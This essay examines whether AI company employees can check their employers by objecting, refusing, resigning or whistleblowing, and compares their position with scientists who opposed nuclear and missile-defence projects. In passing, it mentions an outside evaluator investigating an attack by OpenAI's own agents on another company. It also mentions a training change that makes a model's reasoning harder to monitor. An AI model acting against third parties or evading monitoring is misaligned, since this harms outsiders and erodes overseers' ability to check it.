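# Whether AI company staff can act as a check on their employers: refusal, resignation and whistleblowing

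## What can an employee who objects do, and what would count as a check?

Staff at AI companies have repeatedly tried to change what their employers build, how carefully they build it and whom they sell it to. They have argued in meetings, signed open letters, declined assignments, resigned, and passed information to regulators and journalists. Their employers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define this category by computing power, revenue or both. Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies, and governments have only begun to regulate them, so some people look to the staff as a safeguard.

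A researcher at one of these companies might read the plan for the next training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and find a change that should improve performance but will make the model's written reasoning harder for people to monitor. She thinks the change is unsafe. It departs from the company's safety policy but breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, pointed out that conduct can pose serious risks and violate a company's policies without violating any existing law.

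### Her options

She can object while staying in the organisation, which is called voice. Voice ranges from a private word with a manager to a letter with a thousand signatures. It works if it reaches somebody who can change the plan before the run starts and who either finds the argument convincing or fears the consequences of ignoring it. By staying, she keeps her access to the plans and her say in the next decision. The weakness of voice is that management can easily hold a frank debate every day and still overrule its safety staff each time.

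She can refuse the task because she thinks it wrong. This is narrower than resigning, since she declines only one piece of work and may well keep her job. She then takes no part in that work, whatever the company does next. Her refusal can stop the run only if her work is hard to reassign or enough colleagues refuse with her. Philosophers disagree about how much a refusal is worth if someone else does the task instead.

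An employee who objects can resign, silently or with public reasons, and both are forms of exit. Resigning can influence the company if it minds losing her and understands why she left. She forfeits any unvested equity (shares she would have earned by staying longer) and loses access to inside information. Within a few months, she will know about as much about the company's current plans as a well-read outsider.

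She can tell a regulator. This is whistleblowing, the disclosure by a current or former insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. (A report to the company's own board can be whistleblowing too.) The regulator needs legal power over the matter and people who understand it. Because the run is lawful, an official who agrees with everything she says may have nothing to enforce. She also risks retaliation, which covers dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other harm in return for objecting or disclosing. The law protects some disclosures against retaliation but not others.

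The employee can also tell the press. A journalist doesn't need jurisdiction but does need evidence. That evidence usually belongs to the company, so handing it over without permission is leaking.

A leak is any release of confidential information without permission, whatever the motive, so some leaks are not whistleblowing, such as when an engineer passes a model design to a rival. Whistleblowing does not require a leak either, since a researcher can report a danger through an approved channel. A researcher who gives a newspaper an internal risk assessment may be doing both.

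An employer and its staff may disagree about whether a disclosure was a leak or authorised safety work. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says the company was looking for the source of a September article about the design of its model Astra. It suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. OpenAI's statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI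 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers had objected to the way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that was investigating an attack by OpenAI's own agents on another company, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. OpenAI has not said what the larger breach it alleges consisted of, so an outsider cannot tell from these statements whether the three leaked, did authorised safety work, or did some of each.

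The company has a legitimate interest in drawing the line, whichever account is right. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, grants that executives "rightly fear" an unmanageable workforce, or staff who release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Objectors ought to care about this too, because a company that cannot trust its researchers with secrets will share them with fewer researchers, and fewer people will then be in a position to object.

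### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked how a firm, party or state in decline learns of its problems and recovers. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Leaving is simple and, in a competitive market, it hurts the firm. Complaining is often harder and more stressful, according to Tufts University's short summary of the book, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, but it also explains what is wrong. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, which applies Hirschman's scheme to public policy, calls the signals from exit ambiguous and voice "rich in information". Ten silent departures from a safety team might mean alarm, exhaustion or better offers elsewhere, so management can believe whichever explanation it prefers.

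Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice. When quality falls, the people who care most about it tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. His example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. He thought the competition was part of the problem because it drew away the customers who would otherwise have pressed the managers to improve. Similarly, if an AI company's most worried researchers can quickly find work at a rival, the company could lose its strongest critics and be left with the staff who are least concerned.

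In this scheme, loyalty is the attachment that stops a person from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. Hirschman thought exit still mattered, because a complaint carries most weight when the person making it could leave but has so far chosen to stay. Too much loyalty, though, weakens the objector's position. A researcher who believes that her company is the most responsible of several reckless ones has a reason to stay through almost anything, and if her managers know this, her threat to leave won't influence them.

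The link between how easily people can leave and how much their voice counts may also be less simple than Hirschman's railway example suggests. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to him, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. AI researchers are plausibly in this middle position, because they have other offers but would have to give up unvested equity and a place near the work they care about. Applying the argument to them is conjecture, since the article is about public goods and members of political communities, and a company can dismiss its critics in a way that a state mostly cannot.

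Another difficulty with exit is that a researcher who resigns over a dangerous model still lives in the same world as the model, whereas a customer who changes brands escapes the bad product. Hirschman recognised this problem for public goods and public evils, and he thought that a member who still cared about the outcome would have to resign in protest and keep fighting from outside. Tufts University's summary notes that leaving at least ends a person's complicity, though this does little for someone who wants to stop the training run.

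### Four sources of leverage

A company that disagrees with employees who object needs a reason to give way. Staff can give it one by withholding scarce labour, giving outsiders information they lack, damaging the company's recruitment and reputation, or using a formal role in its procedures.

The argument that scarce labour gives AI employees power comes mainly from Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*. He attributed AI activists' successes up to that time to a shared culture and high bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm the other side in a dispute while withstanding the harm to oneself. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, had similarly said that researchers should "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand. Belfield cited press reports of specialists with little or no industry experience earning $300,000 to $500,000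 a year. He also noted that large technology companies sell services that need constant maintenance, so they cannot easily wait out a dispute with the people who maintain them.

This evidence is old by the standards of the field. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) repeats the claim about bargaining power but relies on Belfield for it, so it is hardly independent support. Bargaining power also varies among workers, and a researcher with a rare speciality has far more of it than a contractor who labels data. High pay is an awkward indicator of it, because it shows both how much the company needs the researcher and how much she stands to lose. Hirschman's problem is also sharper for scarce workers. Scarcity makes her threat to leave credible, but once she leaves, she can no longer use that threat, and the company has one critic fewer.

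A single well-explained resignation can damage a company's recruitment by putting off people who have not joined yet. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that companies are scared of their staff seeing them as "the bad guys", because they would then struggle to keep and hire the people they need. That is plausible. He also thinks public pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it, but he is campaigning for more of that pressure and urges staff to join in, so this is best treated as a claim to test. Belfield adds that companies are also exposed to public opinion through what they sell, more so if they sell to consumers than to other firms.

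A formal role can shift the burden of acting to management. Suppose company policy requires a named safety lead to sign a risk report before a training run begins, and the researcher holds that post. If she refuses to sign, the run can't start unless management overrules her, replaces her or rewrites the rule, and each of those steps leaves a record. An ordinary objection lapses if nobody responds to it. The strength of the role depends on who can override her and whether anyone outside the company would hear about it. If the chief executive can reassign the sign-off by email, the role gives her no more power than an ordinary objection would.

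### What staff know that outsiders do not

Information is the one form of leverage that a single junior employee may hold in full, and it matters most for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that once a model is on sale, users report its faults, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. A model that only the developer's own staff can use gets none of this outside scrutiny. It may also be riskier than the public version, because companies often keep "helpful-only" models for research, which comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to change code or start training runs. Regulators have no reliable, independent way to establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power,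 where American inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found no governance of internal deployment in April of that year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since filled part of the gap. Both address internal use and call for quarterly summaries, as well as incident reports due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But Kwon and Casper point out that regulators receive summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification.

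The researcher has read the plan before the run begins. The state receives an incident report only after something has gone wrong, and the company's own quarterly summary may arrive when the run is already over. The researcher's colleagues may also know which safeguards the internal version lacks, which test results the published report left out, and whether anybody followed the safety policy when the deadline came close. Transformer calls whistleblowing "likely the only way" that outsiders could learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* identifies trade secrecy and copyright as possible obstacles to disclosure, and for that reason suggests whistleblowing as a suitable response.

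Transformer's remark extends to AI workers, who may not know their own company's standards, and this seriously limits their ability to act as a check. An insider sees only part of the company's work. A researcher may know that a new training method hides the model's reasoning but not that another team has built a different monitor to compensate. A partial disclosure can therefore mislead the public as well as inform it, so a company that asks her to raise the matter internally before going to a newspaper has a reason beyond avoiding embarrassment.

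### Grading the result

A check, in the usual constitutional sense, is a power to stop or slow someone else's decision. Few employees have a power that definite. Their actions have effects of different strengths, so most can't be judged simply by whether they worked. These effects can be sorted into five grades.

| Outcome | In the researcher's case | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reversed | The company cancels the run or drops the disputed change | It may bring the plan back later |
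| Decision delayed | The run starts two months late | A delay without new safeguards moves only the date |
| Cost imposed | The run goes ahead, but the company loses staff, pays more to recruit or faces an inquiry | A rich company may regard this as a price worth paying |
| Information made public | Outsiders learn what the plan is and why she objected | Somebody with power still has to use the information |
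| No visible effect | The run proceeds on schedule and nobody outside notices | Managers may have made private changes |

One act can produce several of these effects. Only reversal and delay change the current decision. A cost may change the next one, and publicity works only through other people. The grades measure influence, not whether the objection is right. A reversal goes in the top row even if the researcher is mistaken and the run would have been harmless and useful. Employees who can block a bad decision can also block a good one, which is a fair part of the companies' case against treating staff dissent as a safeguard.

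The cause of the outcome is harder to establish. Suppose the company postpones the run three weeks after her letter. Its chips may have arrived late, or a large customer may have asked for more tests. Or the test result that alarmed her may also have alarmed her managers, who would have postponed the run without her letter.

Real cases have the same gap. In April 2018 fifty researchers pledged to boycott collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared its joint centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. Belfield writes that the university soon "clarified" that it would not work on such weapons. If it had been planning to, the boycott reversed a decision. Otherwise the boycott obtained a public assurance, which has some value but belongs several rows lower. Later that year 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment,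 and the company ended forced arbitration for its full-time staff. Belfield says the walkout "contributed" to the change, and the evidence he gives does not support a stronger claim.

Companies and organisers are both unreliable sources on whether an objection changed a decision. A company has a motive to deny that it gave way, since admitting it encourages more objections, while organisers have a motive to claim the credit. Influence can also go unrecorded, because managers who expect an uproar may never propose the plan. The best evidence is a document or a candid account from the people who made the decision, showing what they would have done without pressure from staff. Failing that, the case that an objection mattered is stronger if the company's change matches the demand in detail and comes before any other pressure to make it, and stronger still if similar plans went ahead at companies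 where nobody objected.

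## What happened when scientists refused to build weapons?

Governments eventually open many of their files on weapons programmes, so historians can read what officials wrote about the objectors at the time and what they planned to do despite the objections. Disputes at companies usually lack this kind of evidence. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because the employer was usually a state, which in 1944 and 1945 was at war and could prosecute people for talking. But like AI company staff, the objectors could stay and argue, decline the work or leave.

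### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with a British team under James Chadwick. Los Alamos was the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme run by General Leslie Groves. Rotblat took part only because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his.

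Rotblat first explained his departure publicly four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), where he warned that he had omitted personal matters that were still important. *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from that essay, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Soviet soldiers were then dying in their thousands fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that the remark betrayed an ally. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, talked to him about the arms race that might follow the war. Rotblat could also see that the work was slow even with American resources, which made a German bomb look less and less likely.

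Rotblat decided to leave after Chadwick told him that Germany was not working on a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, dates this conversation to October 1944, while the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* puts it in November. Either way, he had stayed for more than six months after Groves's remark at the dinner. The historian Stan Norris points to this gap and thinks the news about Germany explains the resignation better than the remark does. Rotblat's later interviews support Norris's view.

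When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick dossier on him. Security agents had concluded that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. The dossier contained a little truth, since Rotblat had been visiting an acquaintance in Santa Fe with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. But the agents had also recorded dates and details of conversations that he could disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

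The chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He really was worried about her (she did not survive the war), which made the story easy to believe. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was leaving. The ban removed most of the influence his resignation might have had, because colleagues who shared his doubts could not learn that he had acted on them.

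Rotblat later tried to explain why those colleagues stayed. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the theory worked, and would join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once the German danger had gone, but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work. His account is based on his impressions from conversations, and he was not neutral. But it shows the risk of waiting until after the test to object, which left about three weeks between the test on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

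Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a talk in which Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued that Rotblat's superiors pushed him out. In December 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project, who wanted to go home and see their former chief, a known communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to take British or American citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, adds that Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in having Rotblat back at Liverpool, where he would be England's most experienced person on the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Brown calls the departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 essay suggests, "but no less noble".

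Both accounts can be true, since Rotblat may have wanted to leave for reasons of conscience while the people who had to approve his departure had practical reasons to agree. If so, we can learn little from his case about how a state treats a refuser it badly wants to keep.

The state's only response was to protect its secret. The project went ahead at the same speed, so Rotblat's departure counts as having no visible effect on the earlier scale of outcomes. The consequences for Rotblat lasted decades. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964. When he decided in 1949 to leave nuclear physics for a medical college, Chadwick told him that the move would keep him out of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and it did until he was 86. Contrary to legend, his break with weapons work was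 also incomplete. Brown noted in his talk that Rotblat spent some years after the war teaching nuclear physics to students he knew would join the British atomic programme.

Joseph Rotblat eventually influenced nuclear policy through the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him. But that influence came from decades of campaigning, which he could have done without resigning from the Manhattan Project in 1944. Many scientists who stayed to the end later campaigned too.

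The Department of Energy calls Joseph Rotblat the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons. In *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham names Max Born and Lise Meitner among the few physicists who had earlier refused to take any part in the project. Neither his departure nor their refusals stopped it.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, another part of the Manhattan Project, tried to influence policy by voicing their concerns. The laboratory had designed the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, and most of that job was done by the spring of 1945, so they had time to think about policy but little work left that they could refuse to do.

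The Chicago group also acted late. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The group formed its own committee only after hearing of this conclusion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist James Franck chaired it, and its seven members included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction and helped persuade the American government to start the project.

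*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against a surprise atomic attack on a city, mainly on strategic grounds. It said the basic science was common knowledge, so secrecy could protect the United States for no more than a few years. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. A surprise attack would make it very hard to persuade anyone afterwards that America wanted international control of atomic weapons. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. America could then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

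The Franck Report also had an argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, it would begin the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, so the United States should delay the demonstration as long as possible and build up its stockpile first. An official could accept this without sharing any of the scientists' moral concerns. The forecast of an arms race was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

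The government passed the question of a demonstration to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, four scientists of at least equal standing: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), dated 16 June, they acknowledged a duty to use the weapons to help save American lives. They also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. But they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

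Szilard then turned from the committees to the president and circulated a first petition on 3 July. In the cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded colleagues that the world condemned Germans who had kept silent about the immoral acts of the Nazis. Some colleagues objected to the petition's wording, so he softened it. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the version dated 17 July, no longer opposed all use of the bomb. It asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless America had published its detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then.

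Seventy people at Chicago signed this version, counting Szilard. The total across all the related petitions is less certain. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who had signed at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, went through the archive decades later and, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted about 152 signers of three petitions: 18 on a version of 13 July, 67 on the Chicago version of 17 July and at least 67 at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge text was different and recommended describing and demonstrating the weapon before its unrestricted use.

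More people might have signed the petition if they had been able to. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that military authorities stopped its circulation at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. Groves's rule of telling people only what their own job required had already excluded nearly all the potential signers, because most workers on the project did not know they were building a bomb.

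Groves suggested the petition's route to the president. Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, and on 19 July he reluctantly gave the papers to Compton. Compton sent them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded them to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put them in the secret file, and Truman never saw them.

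Gest found two documents that show what officials were thinking. Nichols had recommended sending the papers to the president, "with the proper comments", because this would help to confine the scientists to official channels. In a War Department memorandum of May 1946, Captain Gordon Arneson gave three reasons why nobody had done so: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been free to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. Arneson thus used the panel, which had rejected the Chicago group's proposal, as evidence that the group had been heard.

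Officials could also choose how to describe scientific opinion. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) gave Compton the results of a ballot of 150 people at the laboratory. Fifteen per cent wanted whatever military use would be most effective. Forty-six per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Another 26 per cent wanted an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, and 13 per cent wanted no military use at all. Nichols later added the first two figures and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 an American magazine instead combined the second and third figures, presenting the poll as 72 per cent in favour of a demonstration before full use.

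The petition probably wouldn't have changed Truman's decision even if he had read it. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, had dissented from the recommendation to use the bomb without warning, and he told Truman in person that an invasion of Japan would be unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully, and the plan did not change. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had thought about a demonstration of the bomb and decided against it. Even Gest, who regretted that the petition never reached Truman, agreed with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for anyone to reverse it.

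Some scientists suffered for signing Szilard's petition, though it is hard to say how many. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (Groves, 1945) shows that Groves was asking a British official for evidence against Szilard before the final petition existed. The effort failed, and Szilard kept his reputation and his career. Less famous signers had less protection. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few of them continued in weapons work, because some could not get security clearance and others did not want to continue. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text with the signers' job titles, found those titles in two government lists that marked each person "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date their employment ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The inference is reasonable, but the Chicago laboratory was shrinking after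 the war anyway, and the dates don't show why people left.

Officials kept the scientists' objections secret even after the military reason for secrecy had passed. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret, and an officer explained that readers might otherwise conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not release it until 1958. The Franck Report was published in May 1946, but with cuts. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered one sentence that censors had typed over and inked out, although it contained no military secret. As far as he could read it, Franck's committee had feared that sudden use of the bomb "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

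The objectors lost the decision they cared about most, but their protest left behind an organised group of scientists and had some influence on who would make later decisions. The Chicago group released the report as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, and Congress gave control to a civilian commission in 1946.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Commission had a General Advisory Committee of senior scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer. In October 1949, weeks after news of the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an urgent programme to build the "Super". This hydrogen bomb would get its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

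All eight members at the meeting advised against it. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he reluctantly saw no case for holding back. In their report of 30 October 1949, the eight gave technical and moral reasons. The design then under study might not work, and it would need large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen that American reactors could make only by producing less plutonium for atomic bombs. They still put the chance of building the Super successfully within five years at better than even.

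Six members added that such a bomb could become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement calling it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggesting that the United States ask other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The difference mattered politically because a president could have adopted Fermi and Rabi's position and kept the option of building the bomb if Moscow refused.

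These objectors had more formal access than any others in this history. The government had asked for their opinion through an official advisory body, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. On 31 January 1950, Truman nevertheless ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, after a meeting with his advisers that lasted about seven minutes. By most accounts he asked whether the Russians could build one, was told that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

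Competition with the Soviet Union is most of the explanation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted the weapon, and Teller and Lawrence, who had scientific authority of their own, lobbied for it. The public was kept out of the argument because the committee's report remained classified until the 1970s, and its members could not tell voters what they had told the president.

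Some physicists refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War, declined to join the programme but went back after the Korean War broke out in June 1950. Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, considered resigning from the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee but stayed.

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which removed the technical objection. Oppenheimer later called it "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against trying it, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, well within the committee's five years. The discovery did not change the strength of the moral case, but the committee had tied that case to a claim about engineering, so much of the resistance ended when the engineering improved.

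Most of the eight suffered little for their advice, but Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. In 1954 the commission held a hearing into his loyalty, with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb among the charges, and then voted four to one against him. The majority based its decision on his character and associations. His 1949 advice was only part of the cause, since he had other enemies and had lied about a wartime approach from a Soviet contact. The decision was still a clear warning to anyone the government might ask for frank advice. The Department of Energy annulled it in 2022, 55 years after his death.

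### The Göttingen Eighteen

In April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor of West Germany, wanted the country's new army to have tactical nuclear weapons, and he told the press they were little more than a development of artillery. On 12 April eighteen leading West German nuclear scientists replied in a public statement, the Göttingen declaration. The signers included Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission; Werner Heisenberg; Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker; and Max Born, who had refused to join the Allied bomb project during the war. Several of the signers had worked on the wartime German uranium programme that had frightened Rotblat.

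The Göttingen Manifesto first stated that a single tactical bomb could have an effect like that of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, so the comparison of tactical weapons with artillery was false. It then argued that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by renouncing nuclear weapons of every kind. None of the signers would take part in making, testing or using them. They did not ask the great powers to disarm, and they accepted that mutual fear of hydrogen bombs was helping to keep the peace. This made it harder to dismiss them as pacifists or communists, although Adenauer complained that they were judging matters of foreign policy they didn't understand.

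Chancellor Konrad Adenauer invited a delegation to Bonn five days later. They issued a joint statement after the meeting saying that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons, and that the government therefore had no reason to ask the scientists to work on them. The signers kept their posts, and no other group of refusers in this history received such a quick and courteous answer from a head of government.

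The answer also conceded little, because Adenauer had already promised his allies in 1954 that West Germany would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its own territory, as one of the conditions for rearming and joining NATO. The scientists had declined work that nobody was openly offering. In 1957 Adenauer wanted access to American weapons, and he did not give way on that. His party won an absolute majority in the September election. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with modern weapons within NATO, which meant missiles and aircraft able to carry nuclear warheads that stayed in American custody.

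Adenauer's government had not given up on producing nuclear weapons, and at each turning point the decisive pressure came from another government. In late 1957, months after the meeting in Bonn, his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, was negotiating with France and Italy over joint work on nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended that plan when he returned to power in 1958, because he wanted a French bomb under French control. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, after long bargaining with the United States and other allies.

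The declaration by the Eighteen probably had smaller effects. It gave scientific authority to the large protest movement of 1958 and helped make a national bomb embarrassing for a German politician to propose. Because of it, every later government also knew that a bomb programme would have to start without the country's best nuclear physicists. Few people in West Germany could replace them, so their refusal could have been a serious obstacle, but no government ever tested it.

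### David Parnas and the Star Wars pledge

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon became known as Star Wars. Its planners imagined satellites and ground stations that would detect a Soviet attack, track thousands of warheads among decoys and destroy them in flight. Computers would have to run the battle because people could not react quickly enough.

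David Parnas, an American-trained software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, joined a panel that advised the programme on this computing problem, for $1,000 a day. He had consulted for the US Navy for years and did not object to military work in general. In June 1985 he resigned and sent in a set of short essays explaining why, which he published that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

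His argument starts from a difference between software and other engineering products. If a bridge holds a ten-tonne lorry and a twenty-tonne lorry, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold a fifteen-tonne one, because small changes in load produce small changes in strain. A program, however, can work for one input and fail completely for the next, because a single wrong instruction may matter only in a rare combination of circumstances. Large programs have so many possible states that testers can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

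Software engineers cope with this by letting people use the program and correcting the errors they run into. Parnas had never seen a large program work properly the first time it faced real conditions, and he thought a missile defence would have to. Its designers could not know what the Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, because Soviet engineers would choose them to defeat the system. The attack might destroy some of the sensors and computers. Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear war, and a simulation would contain only the problems its programmers had thought of. The battle would be over within an hour or so, leaving no time to find and fix an error.

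Parnas also argued that the proposed remedies would not solve the problem. Mathematical proofs of correctness worked for small programs, but they required an exact statement of what the program should do, and no one could write that for an unknown attack. Artificial intelligence and automatic programming did not remove the difficulty. He concluded that the United States could never trust the system enough to give up its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that the system might work and build more missiles to overwhelm it.

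The remaining panel members disagreed. In a report at the end of 1985, they accepted that the tightly centralised designs then under discussion were unworkable, but argued that a looser network, whose parts could fight independently, would tolerate failures and be easier to test. This is a serious reply, because a defence that stops most warheads doesn't need perfect software. Parnas answered that the parts would still have to share information and that nobody could test them together under attack. A 1988 independent review by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was closer to Parnas's view. It found a significant probability that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in a real war.

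Parnas lost a consulting fee but kept his professorship. The panel continued without him, so the programme lost very little labour. His resignation had an effect because his essays gave journalists and members of Congress an argument they could follow, from an expert who had seen the plans and did not object to defence research.

Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois organised a collective refusal in the same year. Signers of their pledge called the programme ill-conceived and dangerous and promised neither to seek nor to accept its money. By May 1986 the organisers counted about 6,500 signatures, including some 3,700 from professors and senior researchers. They said 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's twenty leading physics departments had signed.

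Congress still increased the programme's funding each year, from about $1.4 billion for 1985 to $2.8 billion for 1986, $3.2 billion for 1987 and $3.6 billion for 1988. Most of this went to military contractors and government laboratories, where few people had signed, and the programme's university office still received many more proposals than it could fund. A professor who signed gave up one possible grant and could apply elsewhere, which partly explains why so many signed.

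However, the budget grew much more slowly than Reagan wanted. For 1987 his administration asked for about $4.8 billion and got only two-thirds of it. The pledge may have contributed, because it undermined the claim that the best scientists supported the programme. But Congress was also trying to reduce a large deficit, and many members feared for the treaty that limited missile defences. In 1987 the American Physical Society also reported that laser and particle-beam weapons needed at least another decade of research before anyone could judge them. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and the Clinton administration closed the programme under its original name in 1993. The objectors probably hindered the programme, but it would be hard to show that they did more than that.

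### What separated the cases

Being hard to replace mattered less than one might expect. The Göttingen Eighteen were probably the hardest to replace, but their government was not openly asking them to build anything. In the other cases, the state already had enough willing people. Rotblat was one physicist in a very large project, Los Alamos could start on the hydrogen bomb without Bethe, and the pledge reached the universities while most of the work was elsewhere. Refusers are rarely the only people who can build a weapon, and none of these cases shows what happens when they are and the government is determined to have it.

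Acting together helped mainly when it was public. When Joseph Rotblat resigned alone from the Manhattan Project, security officials had his departure explained as a family matter. They suppressed the 1945 petitions, which had about 150 signatures, almost as easily, because they controlled the route to the president. When eighteen West German scientists declared in the newspapers in 1957 that they would not work on nuclear weapons, it led to a meeting with the chancellor within a week.

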